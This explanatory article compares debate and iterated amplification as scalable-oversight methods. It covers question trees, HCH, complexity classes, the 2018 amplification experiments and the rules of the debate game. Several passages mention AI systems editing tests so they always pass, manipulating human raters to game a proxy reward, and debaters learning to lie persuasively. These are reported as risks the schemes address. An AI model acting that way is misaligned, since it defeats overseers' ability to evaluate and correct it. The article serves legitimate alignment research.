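# AI safety via debate and iterated amplification: how the two schemes differ in structure and why it matters

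## The problem both schemes address and the question tree they share

Debate and iterated amplification are two methods for training an AI system on questions that its human supervisors can't answer and whose answers they can't check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI models argue over a question in front of a human judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes that a person answer a hard question by asking copies of an AI model easier subquestions, and that the model then learn to give the person's final answer directly.

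Researchers classify both methods as scalable oversight, which *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes as the study of whether an overseer with limited resources can still evaluate and steer a more capable system. So far the field consists of proposals and trials, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

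### Where human feedback runs out

A model needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. In supervised learning, the model learns to reproduce example answers it is given. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts and shifts toward those that receive higher rewards. For a few tasks, a computer program can generate the signal. In Go, for example, a program can apply the rules to determine who won, however strong the players are. For most useful tasks, no such program exists, so people have to supply the examples or rewards.

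People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph or steering a robot arm toward a block, and a model can imitate them. Other tasks are easier to judge than to demonstrate. Hardly anyone can work the joints of an unfamiliar robot so that it does a backflip, yet most people can say which of two attempts looks better. Geoffrey Irving says in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019) that he is bad at gymnastics but can recognise a graceful flip. For some tasks, a person can neither demonstrate a good answer nor recognise one, because an answer that looks fine may contain a flaw too subtle for that person to notice.

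Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the current example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The project involves many separate decisions, most with several defensible options, and some rules that nobody thinks to write down. For instance, the agent should not compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then build the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished work directly, and an agent trained with a careless reward may learn to cheat. Li and colleagues point out that AI systems trained in slightly misconfigured programming environments often edit the tests so that they always pass.

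Waiting for the outcome instead, such as years of economic growth after an economic policy, provides some evidence but makes learning very slow. For public transit systems, Christiano and colleagues put the delay before each new data point at ten years. The usual substitute is a proxy that people can measure today, such as users' reported satisfaction. A proxy may track the real goal quite well until a model optimises it hard. The model may then learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate the people who give the ratings. Economists call this Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

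Both schemes respond by giving the person help from the kind of system being trained. A model can point out a flaw that the person missed. If the alleged flaw is spurious, another model can explain why, and so on until the dispute reaches something the person can judge. Alternatively, the person can split the question and let models work on the pieces. Either way, the reasoning forms a tree.

### The question tree

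Christiano and colleagues work out an example in which a city has to choose between two designs for a public transit system. Here is part of their tree, with their tasks rephrased as questions:

- Which of the two designs is better?
  - Which is more useful?
    - Which routes and groups of users does each serve well or badly?
    - How much capacity will each have, and how many people will ride?
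    - How do speeds, delays and breakdowns compare?
  - Which costs less in total?
    - What will each cost the city in landscape and disruption?
    - What will construction cost?
    - What will maintenance cost over the years?
    - How should costs now weigh against costs later?
      - What interest would the city pay on its debt?
      - What would the money earn in other uses?
      - How much does the city prefer benefits sooner?
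  - What could go wrong with each design?

The *branching factor* is the number of subquestions a question splits into. Here it is three for the top question and four for the question about total cost. The *depth* is the number of levels from the top question down to one that a person can settle. A person could probably answer the question about interest on the city's debt by looking up what similar cities pay, so that line of the tree ends there, three levels below the top. A question where a line ends is a *leaf*.

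Some leaves are questions of value rather than fact, such as how much a city should prefer benefits sooner. Value judgments also arise higher in the tree, wherever someone has to weigh usefulness against cost or decide which risks are acceptable. Christiano and colleagues hope that a model will learn these judgments while it learns to answer the factual questions. They also allow the decomposition to be clumsy and wasteful, as long as the subanswers help at all with the question above them.

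In debate, the branches are possible replies instead of subquestions. If one debater claims that the first design is cheaper, the opponent may attack the construction estimate, the maintenance estimate or anything else that bears on the claim. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that both schemes work on one large tree. He said each point has two to ten subquestions when a human does the splitting, and far more possible next statements in a debate.

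If every question has *q* subquestions and the tree is *d* levels deep, the tree has *q*<sup>*d*</sup> leaves. Three subquestions and three levels make 27 leaves, which a diligent official could get through in a week or two. Ten subquestions and ten levels make ten billion. People can't work through a tree that large, so each scheme must give them a reason to trust an answer when they have looked at only a small part of what supports it.

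### HCH and the assumption behind it

Christiano called the ideal case, in which the whole tree is filled in, HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, explained it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as one model of what a good answer is, namely the answer a human would give if she could ask copies of herself subquestions, and they could ask further copies, and so on.

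In *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the research organisation Ought, each worker has 15 minutes. A worker asked "What is 351 × 5019?" could ask a second worker for 300 × 5019 and a third for 51 × 5019, then add 1,505,700 and 255,969. Each helper can split the work again in the same way. Ought caps the total number of calls to a human, and HCH is the limiting case with no cap. HCH is a thought experiment because it needs unlimited copies of one person, and time must stop for each copy while she waits for her answers.

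The subquestions have to get easier further down the tree. If every copy passed the question on unchanged, no copy would ever work on it, and the definition wouldn't determine an answer.

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, a commenter asked Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2018) about a version of this tree with ten levels, in which each person has one day to think and can make ten queries to the level below. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could also pass along references to material without reading it all. He added that most people are less optimistic, and the commenter was too, because a single day is too short to become fluent even in calculus. The tree contains over a billion days of work, or about three million years, so there is plenty of labour. But it is unclear whether a billion people could jointly do physics that none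 of them has had time to learn, and Christiano's guess is only an intuition.

Debate and amplification both assume that the answer to a hard question can rest on steps a human can check one by one. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* calls this the Factored Cognition Hypothesis and states it informally as the claim that each question splits into easier subquestions whose answers settle it. The assumption has to hold at every level of difficulty. If a model can answer very hard questions, but nobody can split the next harder ones into questions the model can answer, amplification may stall there.

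The case in favour draws on ordinary experience. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he does not expect "magic in decision making", and that a very smart person with a better answer should have some way to explain the reasons for it. Christiano and colleagues point out that organisations often outperform any individual member, and argue that copies of a model are easier to coordinate than employees because they can work one after another and have no office politics to manage. The comparison has some force, but less than it first appears to, because an organisation also relies on staff who have spent years learning a subject, and a worker with 15 minutes lacks that knowledge.

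Irving gave the counterexample of someone who has studied years of weather records and can correctly say that it feels like rain tomorrow without being able to break the reasoning into short steps. Machine learning is particularly good at this kind of pattern matching. Irving and colleagues also concede that people routinely reason with complex concepts in ways they cannot formalise, which makes such reasoning hard to debate. Even when all the steps can be stated, a long argument can contain an error that neither debater can find.

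### Combining the branches or following one path

In amplification, a person takes a question from somewhere in the tree and combines the model's answers to the subquestions directly below it, and the model learns to give that combined answer in one step. In debate, two opponents pick one path from the top of the tree to the bottom. Each reply narrows the dispute to a single branch, and the judge decides the whole debate on the point where the path ends. Christiano and colleagues say the largest conceptual difference is who answers the subquestions. In amplification, an independent copy of the model with no stake in the top question answers each one, while in debate the answers come from a debater who is already defending a position.

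A debate can examine a single path instead of the whole tree because an opponent chooses the path. If the claim that one transit design is cheaper is false, at least one of the estimates under it is also false (assuming the estimates settle the claim), and an opponent who wants to win will steer the debate toward that estimate. If a strong opponent searches and finds nothing to attack, that is evidence for all the branches, including those nobody discussed, but the same result from a weak opponent is very little evidence.

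The debate game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one debater gains the other loses, as in chess. The debaters are trained by *self-play*, in which a model plays against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player could do better by changing only their own. Irving and colleagues hope that at every Nash equilibrium of the debate game both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that self-play gets close to such an equilibrium. They say both hopes depend on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

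### What complexity theory adds

Computer scientists classify problems by the resources needed to solve them, and both schemes borrow from this classification. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. *NP* is the class in which a computer can check a "yes" that quickly, given the right evidence. For example, finding values that make a long logical formula true may take enormous effort, but anyone who has the values can check them by plugging them in. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, in the same sense, however long it takes. PSPACE contains both P and NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger than either.

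Irving and colleagues treat the human as a fast algorithm and match each way of training to a complexity class. If the human answers questions directly and a model imitates the answers, as in supervised learning, training can reach the problems in P. If the model proposes a solution and the human only checks it, as in reinforcement learning, training can reach the problems in NP. In a debate, an opponent replies to the first debater, who can then reply back. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, perfect play reaches all of PSPACE.

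Amplification also corresponds to PSPACE. This class can be defined through games between two adversaries that last a reasonable number of moves, as in debate, or through recursion to a reasonable depth, as in amplification, where a person calls on copies that call on further copies. In theory, then, the two schemes should have similar power.

Irving and colleagues call the comparison only an analogy. Their judge is limited but never makes a mistake, and their debaters have unlimited computing power. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object to this picture of AI superiority. They argue that no physical computer is likely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP, let alone those in PSPACE. When an AI system seems to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins, it has probably learned something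 about the cases that occur in nature. If they are right, an AI system's advantage over its overseers will often be that it has learned facts they have not. A checkable step would then have to include some way for a person to confirm such a fact, which the formal model does not provide.

### Where the two schemes came from

Amplification is the older idea. Christiano first published his description of HCH in January 2016. He and Dario Amodei are authors of both 2018 papers. Irving and colleagues write that they found debate while trying to understand amplification better, and Irving has called debate a version of amplification.

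Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he had worried splitting up questions would be too inefficient to compete with less safe ways of building powerful AI. He had also been thinking about a series of models in which the first answers questions, the second explains the answers, and the third explains the explanations when those are too hard to follow. The series had no obvious end. Then DeepMind's AlphaGo reached very strong play at Go with the help of an explicit search through possible moves. Irving saw that if the second model looks for flaws in the answer, and the third looks for flaws in the second's criticisms, the series becomes a zero-sum game, a kind of game that machine learning had just proved able to play well.

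## How to run iterated amplification

The game-playing programs that helped Irving arrive at debate train in much the same way as amplification. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, has a neural network that suggests moves and a search that looks ahead from those suggestions to find better ones. The network then learns to suggest the moves the search found. In amplification, a person who puts subquestions to the model takes the place of the search. The key difference, as Christiano and colleagues explain, is that the search in a game-playing program works toward an external goal, winning under the rules of the game, while amplification has no such goal. Its only standard for a good answer comes from how the person splits up a question and combines the replies.

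### The four processes

The procedure starts with a person, *H*, and a model, *X*. In the *amplification step*, they work together as *Amplify(X)*. H receives a question, asks X subquestions one at a time, and gives a final answer after reading X's replies. In the next step, *distillation*, X learns to give the same final answer directly.

A neural network needs far more examples than one person can produce in this way. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second model, *H'*, that learns to imitate H. Four processes run at the same time:

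1. The training program draws a question. H asks a subquestion, X answers it, and H uses the reply to choose the next one. After *k* subquestions, a number that the designer fixes in advance, H gives a final answer. The program saves the whole exchange.
2. H' trains on the saved exchanges. At each point it learns to predict what H did next, whether H asked another subquestion or gave the final answer.
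3. The program draws many more questions, and H' takes H's place in answering them with X's help. This produces a large set of questions paired with answers.
4. X trains on these pairs by supervised learning, so that it can go straight from the question to the answer.

H' has a simpler task than X because it only has to learn how to pick subquestions and combine replies, so it needs far fewer examples. But the replies go from mostly nonsense early in training to mostly right later, and H responds differently in the two cases. H therefore has to keep supplying fresh exchanges until training ends.

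X also helps to produce its own training data, so one bad update could spoil the next answers it learns from. To reduce this risk, Christiano and colleagues have H' consult an average of X's versions from roughly the last 1,000 batches (groups of examples that a model trains on together). Their early experiments suggested that averaging made training more stable, and it hardly slowed X's learning.

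Other versions keep the same loop but give the person less of the work. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) describes a single model that learns to split questions, answer them and combine the answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) suggests that X could take the person's place for a fixed share of the questions, or more often when it is confident.

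### From simple answers to harder ones

At first, X answers at random and can't help H. H can still answer some questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. Once X can answer simple questions, H can correctly answer slightly harder ones by splitting them into simple pieces for X. X then learns these answers too, which makes it a better assistant for even harder questions. The target that X imitates therefore changes as X improves. At each point, Amplify(X) should be a little better than X alone, because H uses judgment to combine several of X's answers.

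OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes the same process in explicit stages, using the example of defending a computer network. People first demonstrate very small tasks, such as deciding whether one line in a log file is suspicious, and the model learns to do them. People then break slightly larger tasks into parts that the model can help with. At the highest level, a person might split the defence of a set of servers and routers into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. The person must be able to do the smallest tasks herself and split any larger task into clear parts.

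Evans and colleagues compare these two requirements to the parts of a recursive program, which has a *base case* that it solves directly and a *recursive step* that reduces every other case to smaller ones.

In the 2018 experiments, X trained on a mix of shallow and deep questions from the beginning. The training answers for the deep questions were unreliable until X had learned the shallow ones, so X learned the questions in order of depth without a schedule.

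### A worked example with permutations

One of the tasks Christiano and colleagues used is a small example of the process. A *permutation* is a rearrangement of a fixed set of items, like a shuffle that always moves the cards the same way. Suppose there are eight positions, and each shuffle moves the card in position 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 5, 5 to 3, 3 to 6, and 6 to 1. The task is to find where the card that starts in position 1 ends up after 13 shuffles.

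Mathematicians write one shuffle as σ and 13 shuffles as σ<sup>13</sup>, the 13th power of σ. H knows two rules for splitting up a power:

σ<sup>2*n*</sup>(*x*) = σ<sup>*n*</sup>(σ<sup>*n*</sup>(*x*))

σ<sup>2*n*+1</sup>(*x*) = σ(σ<sup>*n*</sup>(σ<sup>*n*</sup>(*x*)))

In words, an even number of shuffles is the same as half that number done twice, and an odd number needs one more shuffle at the end. H can also look up the effect of a single shuffle and always get the correct answer. Christiano and colleagues call this lookup a *primitive question*. Apart from X's replies, it is H's only source of information about the particular permutation.

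To answer the question about 13 shuffles, H takes three steps:

1. H asks X where position 1 leads after six shuffles. The correct reply is 3.
2. H asks X where position 3 leads after six shuffles. The correct reply is 8.
3. H looks up where one shuffle moves the card in position 8, and finds 5.

The answer is 5, and X trains on the question about 13 shuffles paired with that answer. X was able to answer each six-shuffle question without subquestions of its own because it had trained on other examples in which H' split six shuffles into three and three. It had learned about three shuffles from examples in which H' used only lookups, one for each shuffle.

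If X could not answer anything directly, someone would have to work through the whole tree:

- 13 shuffles
  - 6 shuffles
    - 3 shuffles: three lookups
    - 3 shuffles: three lookups
  - 6 shuffles
    - 3 shuffles: three lookups
    - 3 shuffles: three lookups
  - 1 shuffle: one lookup

That makes 13 lookups, so splitting the question takes as much work as doing the 13 shuffles directly. Each training example unfolds only one level of this tree, which here means two questions to X and one lookup, so training never builds the whole tree. The 63rd power would take 63 lookups in full, but a training example for it still takes two questions and one lookup. Each extra level roughly doubles the size of the full tree but adds no work to a training example.

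### Why the finished model needs no tree

X trains only on the top question and the final answer, so it never has to reproduce the subquestions in between. After training, X works without H or H', reading the permutation and the question and answering in one pass. Christiano and colleagues note that X may well solve the task in a completely different way from H. In the example above, the eight positions form a single loop, so 13 shuffles have the same effect as five. X could learn to spot loops and use this shortcut even though nobody showed it how. Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important because solving the parts of an interesting problem separately is often much less efficient than treating it as a whole.

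*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) follows the same plan. It splits problems only to produce training answers, and the trained model then answers the full problem in one pass. Its tasks include chains of computer commands, which it splits into single commands. Another task is to find the longest run in a string of characters. The starting model got 98 to 100% right on strings of the short lengths it had trained on, but only 54.2% on strings of 11 to 83 characters. Skill on small problems didn't carry over to large ones by itself, so a model needs a source of answers to the large ones, which splitting can provide.

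One pass may not be enough, though. Evans and colleagues give the example of multiplying large whole numbers. A person can split 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19 and continue down to single digits. But a small standard neural network can't learn to multiply large numbers in a single pass, even from correct answers, so amplification would fail with that network however well the person split the problems. For other tasks, no model would be good enough. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* points out that a model trained by amplification could not play perfect chess, although HCH, the ideal tree of people consulting copies of themselves, could do so by exploring every line of play. Hubinger says that training reaches HCH only in the limit of infinite data, model size and training time.

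The designer can also keep using the tree after training. Evans and colleagues suggest that a model could answer easy questions in one pass and split up the ones it has low confidence on. This works only if its confidence matches how often it is right.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five artificial tasks. Instead of a person, they used a hand-coded program as H, which split questions by fixed rules. The table lists the tasks and how many times training called the program.

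| Task | What X has to find | How H splits the question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item lands after 2 to 63 applications of a permutation | Into two halves, with one more application if the number is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined in terms of earlier variables | Into the values of the two variables in its definition | 6,000 |
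| Union find | The label attached to the group of linked points that contains a given point | Into finding a point on the way to the labelled one, then asking for the label from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of one-way links | Into finding the first stop on the way, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\* | Into the same pattern with the first blank filled by 0 and then by 1 | 10,000 |

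Each task's size, such as the number of items in the permutation or points in the network, grew from 8 to 64 during training. X was a Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and it could read the whole permutation or network. Christiano and colleagues had X process each one once and then answer many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster. H and H' never saw the whole permutation or network. The same arrangement could suit a person overseeing work on a document too long to read, since she may be able to split a question about it while looking at only a few passages.

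Three of the tasks break down fairly neatly into smaller pieces. Union find and shortest path need more complicated rules, which rest on similar ideas. In the shortest-path task, H sometimes asks X the same question it is trying to answer. To find the first stop on the way from one point to another, H asks X for one candidate, then gets a second by asking X again or picking a random neighbour. H checks that both are neighbours of the starting point. If both pass, H asks X how far each is from the destination and keeps the closer one. At first X's suggestions are worthless and H falls back on a random neighbour. As X gets better at estimating distances, the comparisons improve its suggestions. Amplification works here by refining X's guesses, even though the subquestion is no easier than the original.

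For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained models on the correct answers by supervised learning. Amplification solved all five tasks, and training was at worst modestly slower than with supervised learning. OpenAI says the aim was to match supervised learning with less information, since X received no correct answers to large problems except those the loop produced.

Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H. The comparison is fair as a measure of outside expertise, which would be scarce if H were a person. With amplification, X still trained on millions of question-and-answer pairs, but H' and earlier versions of X generated them.

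Producing these pairs took about as much computation as training on them, because answering one question took between 3 and 10 calls to X and to H', and X trained on each pair about ten times before the program discarded it. Amplification therefore used roughly twice the computation per question. The experiments took no longer to run, because a second machine produced the pairs while the first one trained X.

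### Accuracy at each depth

For the permutation task, Christiano and colleagues also measured accuracy at each depth. Powers of 2 and 3 are one level deep, since H can answer them with lookups alone. Powers from 4 to 7 are two levels deep, and so on up to powers from 32 to 63, which are five levels deep.

Amplify(X), with H' in place of H, quickly reached perfect accuracy on the 2nd and 3rd powers, which it could answer without X. At every depth, X was less accurate than Amplify(X) because it was trained to imitate Amplify(X). Amplify(X) was slightly less accurate at each depth than X was one level down, because each correct answer depended on several correct answers from X.

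Small errors compound with depth, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose X miscopies 1% of the answers it trains on at every level, its errors are independent, and a wrong reply always leads to a wrong answer. At depth one, X is right 99% of the time. At depth two, both replies have to be right and X has to copy the result correctly, which gives 0.99<sup>3</sup>, or about 97%. At depth *d*, the figure is 0.99 raised to the power 2<sup>*d*</sup> − 1, so at depth five it is 0.99<sup>31</sup>, or about 73%.

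The calculation may be too pessimistic, because a model can become more accurate than the answers it learns from. Random errors form no pattern, so the correct rule may be the easiest thing to learn. *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, a follow-up that used the 2018 code, studied an overseer that sometimes fails and found that the model learned to be more reliable than the overseer. But the model was very small and the tasks were very easy, and the report warns that the set-up doesn't yield many insights. The effect also doesn't protect against an overseer who makes the same mistake every time, since a consistent mistake is as easy to learn as a correct rule.

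### What the experiments leave untested

Before 2018 it was unclear whether a model could learn this way at all, since it trains on answers it helped to produce and no external score corrects it. The experiments show that it can, at least when H makes no mistakes. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments provide no evidence that people can split up the questions that matter, and leave open whether a model could learn to imitate the messier way people would do it. OpenAI reported that it hadn't yet used a real person because that would introduce complications.

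The low number of calls to H is also hard to extrapolate, because H' had to learn only a few exact rules. To imitate a person splitting up a question about public transit, H' would need a good command of language and much else. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more examples. They still expect splitting to be easier to learn than solving, because choosing the next subquestion, with X there to answer it, is strictly easier than doing the whole task alone.

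Evans and colleagues point out another simplification in the 2018 experiments, which trained a new model for each task. Each model split its problems into smaller problems of the same kind, so a question about shortest paths led to more questions about shortest paths. But choosing between two transit designs leads to questions about interest rates, passenger numbers and construction delays, and one model would have to be good at all of them.

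A computer can also work out the correct answers to all five tasks. The researchers could therefore measure whether amplification had succeeded, but a designer using it for its intended purpose could not do this. Finally, X learned only by imitation, although Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would use reinforcement learning.

### Choosing the training questions

The designer has to decide which questions X will train on and how often each kind comes up. The training questions have to cover every subquestion that H might ask, and their subquestions in turn. If X trained only on 13th powers, it would never learn to answer the questions about 6th powers that H asks when working out a 13th power. X would answer those at random, so the answers for 13th powers would never improve.

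Christiano and colleagues gave each of the five depths an equal chance, then picked a power at random within the chosen depth. A fifth of the questions were therefore about the 2nd and 3rd powers, which make up the shallowest group and on which all the others depend. If every power from 2 to 63 had been drawn equally often, only about 3% of X's practice would have been on those two, and more than half would have been on the deepest group, which contains 32 of the 62 powers. Halving a power and rounding down always moves it to the next shallower group, as when 13 becomes 6 and 6 becomes 3, so the subquestions from each group cover the next one evenly.

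For realistic tasks, the designer would start with the questions people care about and then work out which others to add. For example, a set of questions about transit designs would also need questions about municipal debt. The mix of questions also determines how X divides its limited capacity, so adding too many would leave less for the original questions. Evans and colleagues list how best to choose the mix as an open problem.

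A gap in the training questions may be hard to notice, because X can agree almost perfectly with the answers it trains on even when those answers are wrong. Christiano and colleagues let H answer "?" when X's replies were inconsistent or inconclusive, for instance when X named a first stop that wasn't a neighbour of the starting point. If one type of question keeps getting "?", X probably can't handle one of that type's subquestions. The designer can also compare the subquestions H' asks with the questions X trains on.

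### Choosing the number of subquestions

If *k* is too small, H runs out of subquestions before it can answer the question. Under the rules for permutations, computing an odd power takes two questions to X and one lookup. With *k* set at two, H would get only as far as the 12th power when it needed the 13th. The system would do well on even powers and fail on odd ones, unless the designer found a different way to split the question, such as asking for the 7th power and then the 6th.

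With a larger *k*, each training answer takes more calls to X and H', and H has more replies to combine, but the subquestions can be easier. With 13 subquestions, for example, H could work out the 13th power by lookups alone, without X. Evans and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether fine or coarse splits are better for training, and they suggest looking for splits that make the final answer less sensitive to errors in the replies.

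### Choosing when to raise the difficulty

Christiano and colleagues began with problems of size 8 and raised the maximum size whenever X reached 85% accuracy on its training answers. Half of the problems were then of the new maximum size, and the rest were spread across sizes from 8 up to that maximum. They excluded "?" answers when measuring accuracy, because X can predict those easily without having learned the task. They note that ordinary supervised learning needed the same gradual increase in size to learn these tasks in a reasonable time, so the need for it doesn't come from splitting questions.

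*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) analyses a simpler schedule, in which the model trains for one round at each level of difficulty. This schedule is easier to study mathematically, but the model moves to the next level even if it hasn't mastered the current one.

Starting with easy problems seems to help when a model trains on its own answers. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested this on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The original model averaged 31.0%. Training on easy and hard puzzles together raised this to 41.2%, and training on puzzles with two or three people before those with four or five raised it to 44.8%. This order also helped when the training signal came from an oracle, so the benefit isn't specific to models that learn from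 their own answers.

Accuracy drops for a while when the difficulty goes up, even when training is going well. In the 2018 experiments it followed a sawtooth pattern as X caught up with each new size. The warning sign is a drop from which X doesn't recover. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) shows such a drop in models that train on their own answers to slightly longer problems, without splitting the problems up. The models tolerated some errors in those answers. Past a certain point, errors at one length produced more errors at the next, and accuracy collapsed over successive rounds, which the paper calls an "error avalanche". Most of the wrong digits were off by exactly one, the kind of regular pattern a model can learn. A test like the 85% threshold can't rule this out when no correct answers are available, because it measures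 only whether X agrees with its training answers. A designer would need to hold back, at each size, some problems whose answers people can check another way.

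## How to run a debate

Unlike in amplification, the model in debate has no answers to copy and learns only from the judge's verdict. If the judge tends to favour the truth, the model should learn to propose answers that it can defend honestly.

### The rules

Irving and colleagues name their two debaters Alice and Bob. The simplest version of the game has five steps:

1. Alice and Bob both see a question and any material that goes with it. The question might be whether to interview a job applicant, with her résumé attached.
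2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The verdict sets the debaters' rewards, which are zero-sum.

The judge also needs an instruction in plain language. Irving and colleagues suggest, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

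Debaters choose what to argue for, so the rules never force either one to defend a falsehood, whereas one side in a courtroom may have to argue a bad case. If both debaters give the right answer, they compete over who supports it better. Experimenters often depart from this rule and assign one debater a wrong answer, partly because human players may otherwise tell the truth out of habit. If an honest debater can beat every possible liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a model trained to play well should become honest.

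Self-play keeps the two debaters equally strong, which matters because a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. It's unclear how much self-play helps in practice. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, a 2026 test on programming, puzzle and formal mathematics tasks, found that improving only the debater that proposes answers, against an unchanging critic, worked about as well as improving both. But the test picked the best of several outputs instead of training the models, so it may miss benefits that build up over a long training run.

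People can't judge every debate in a training run, so a second model learns to predict their verdicts from a sample of debates they have judged. This predictor can be weaker than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. The designer can check its predictions by having people judge the same debates. Barnes said on the AXRP podcast that the predictor may need fresh human verdicts as the debates improve.

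After training, nobody needs to run the debate past the model's opening answer. A single transcript is weak evidence because the loser may have missed a good objection. Barnes told Filan that the debates are meant to supply a training signal.

### The vacation example

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, then Bob says Bali. If the debate ended there and the judge could correctly rank any two destinations, Bob would win whenever he could name somewhere better than Alice's choice. To be sure of not losing, Alice would have to open with the best destination. The judge would compare only two places, but Alice would have to consider all of them, because Bob could reply with any of them.

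A real judge may rank the two places wrongly because she has overlooked something. Bob, who suggested Bali, is ahead at first because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no good reply, Bob wins.

The judge may feel certain at several points in a debate. After the opening answers, she may have forgotten about the passport and think Bali is obviously right. After Alice's objection, she may think Alaska is obviously right because she has never heard of expedited passports. Her confidence is therefore a poor guide to when to stop. The debate ends when one debater resigns, expecting that no further statement would change the judge's mind. The designer can test whether debates are long enough by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If the last statement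 still swings her to the other side, the method isn't working.

Because the debate follows one path, Alice and Bob never get to Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers.

Suppose that Alice instead responds to Bali by saying, "Wait, no, Hawaii!" Bob should still win, even though Hawaii may be better than both places, because Alice's answer was Alaska and Bali was a good enough reply to it. If Alice could switch without losing, a poor opening answer wouldn't hurt her chances. Training would then do little to make the model open with its best answer, which is the only part anyone uses after training. Switching would also start a new line of argument at every turn.

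In an ordinary discussion, people should change their minds when they hear a good point. Irving and colleagues accept that their rule is unnatural, but they designed it for the end of training, when both debaters already use their best arguments. Earlier in training, the rule also punishes a debater that honestly corrects a mistake. They therefore consider a variant in which a different pair of agents speaks at each step, so that no agent has to defend an earlier agent's error. The judge would then have to rate statements in the middle of a debate, which may be much harder than picking the winner, just as an amateur can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes.

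### Why refuting one point is enough

If Alice gives several reasons for an answer, Bob needs to refute only one of them. In competitive debates between people, by contrast, a debater loses credit for leaving any of the opponent's arguments unanswered. Under that rule, a transcript would have to cover every branch of the argument instead of a single path.

Suppose Bob makes one moving point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. The judge may still want to side with Bob because of the moving point, so her instructions must tell her not to.

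The rule suits an argument that fails if any step fails. It works less well for a conclusion that rests on many pieces of weak evidence, where one piece can be wrong without changing the conclusion. For these cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. Irving and colleagues add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, so this would need testing.

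### The central claim

A debater wins by convincing the judge, whether or not what it says is true. Debate therefore depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates debate with a game in which two players see a photo of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. The players can describe the photo freely, but each may reveal only one pixel. The honest player says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar can't admit that, so he says the animal is a dog playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of grass. The honest player points out that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie has to fit more facts about the picture, until the players disagree about a single pixel and the honest player reveals it.

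Irving and colleagues say that the honest player usually won in their informal games about a photo. This is weak evidence, because they kept no formal results and a photo always contains a pixel that can settle the dispute. There is also some evidence from language models. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs, and took this as support for the central claim. However, in side-by-side comparisons, arguments that went against the models' beliefs tended to be rated higher for quality. The persuasiveness result also concerns what a model believes, which may be false.

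Even if the central claim is true, debate needs three more things to work.

Honesty has to be the best strategy for both debaters at every Nash equilibrium of the game. Irving and colleagues hope each debater will also look for details the other has missed.

Debaters also have to learn to be honest and stay honest during training. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer see any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Training against a pool of earlier versions can help, since some of those versions still lie. The first AlphaGo trained this way, although later versions did not, and no theory guarantees that self-play will converge. Li and colleagues try to make honesty easier to learn with a protocol in which it is a *dominant strategy*, the best choice whatever the opponent does. They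 argue that training is much more stable in such a game than in one where the best strategy depends on how the opponent will respond. Their proof also covers each individual question, whereas a guarantee about average win rates would allow dishonesty on a small fraction of questions.

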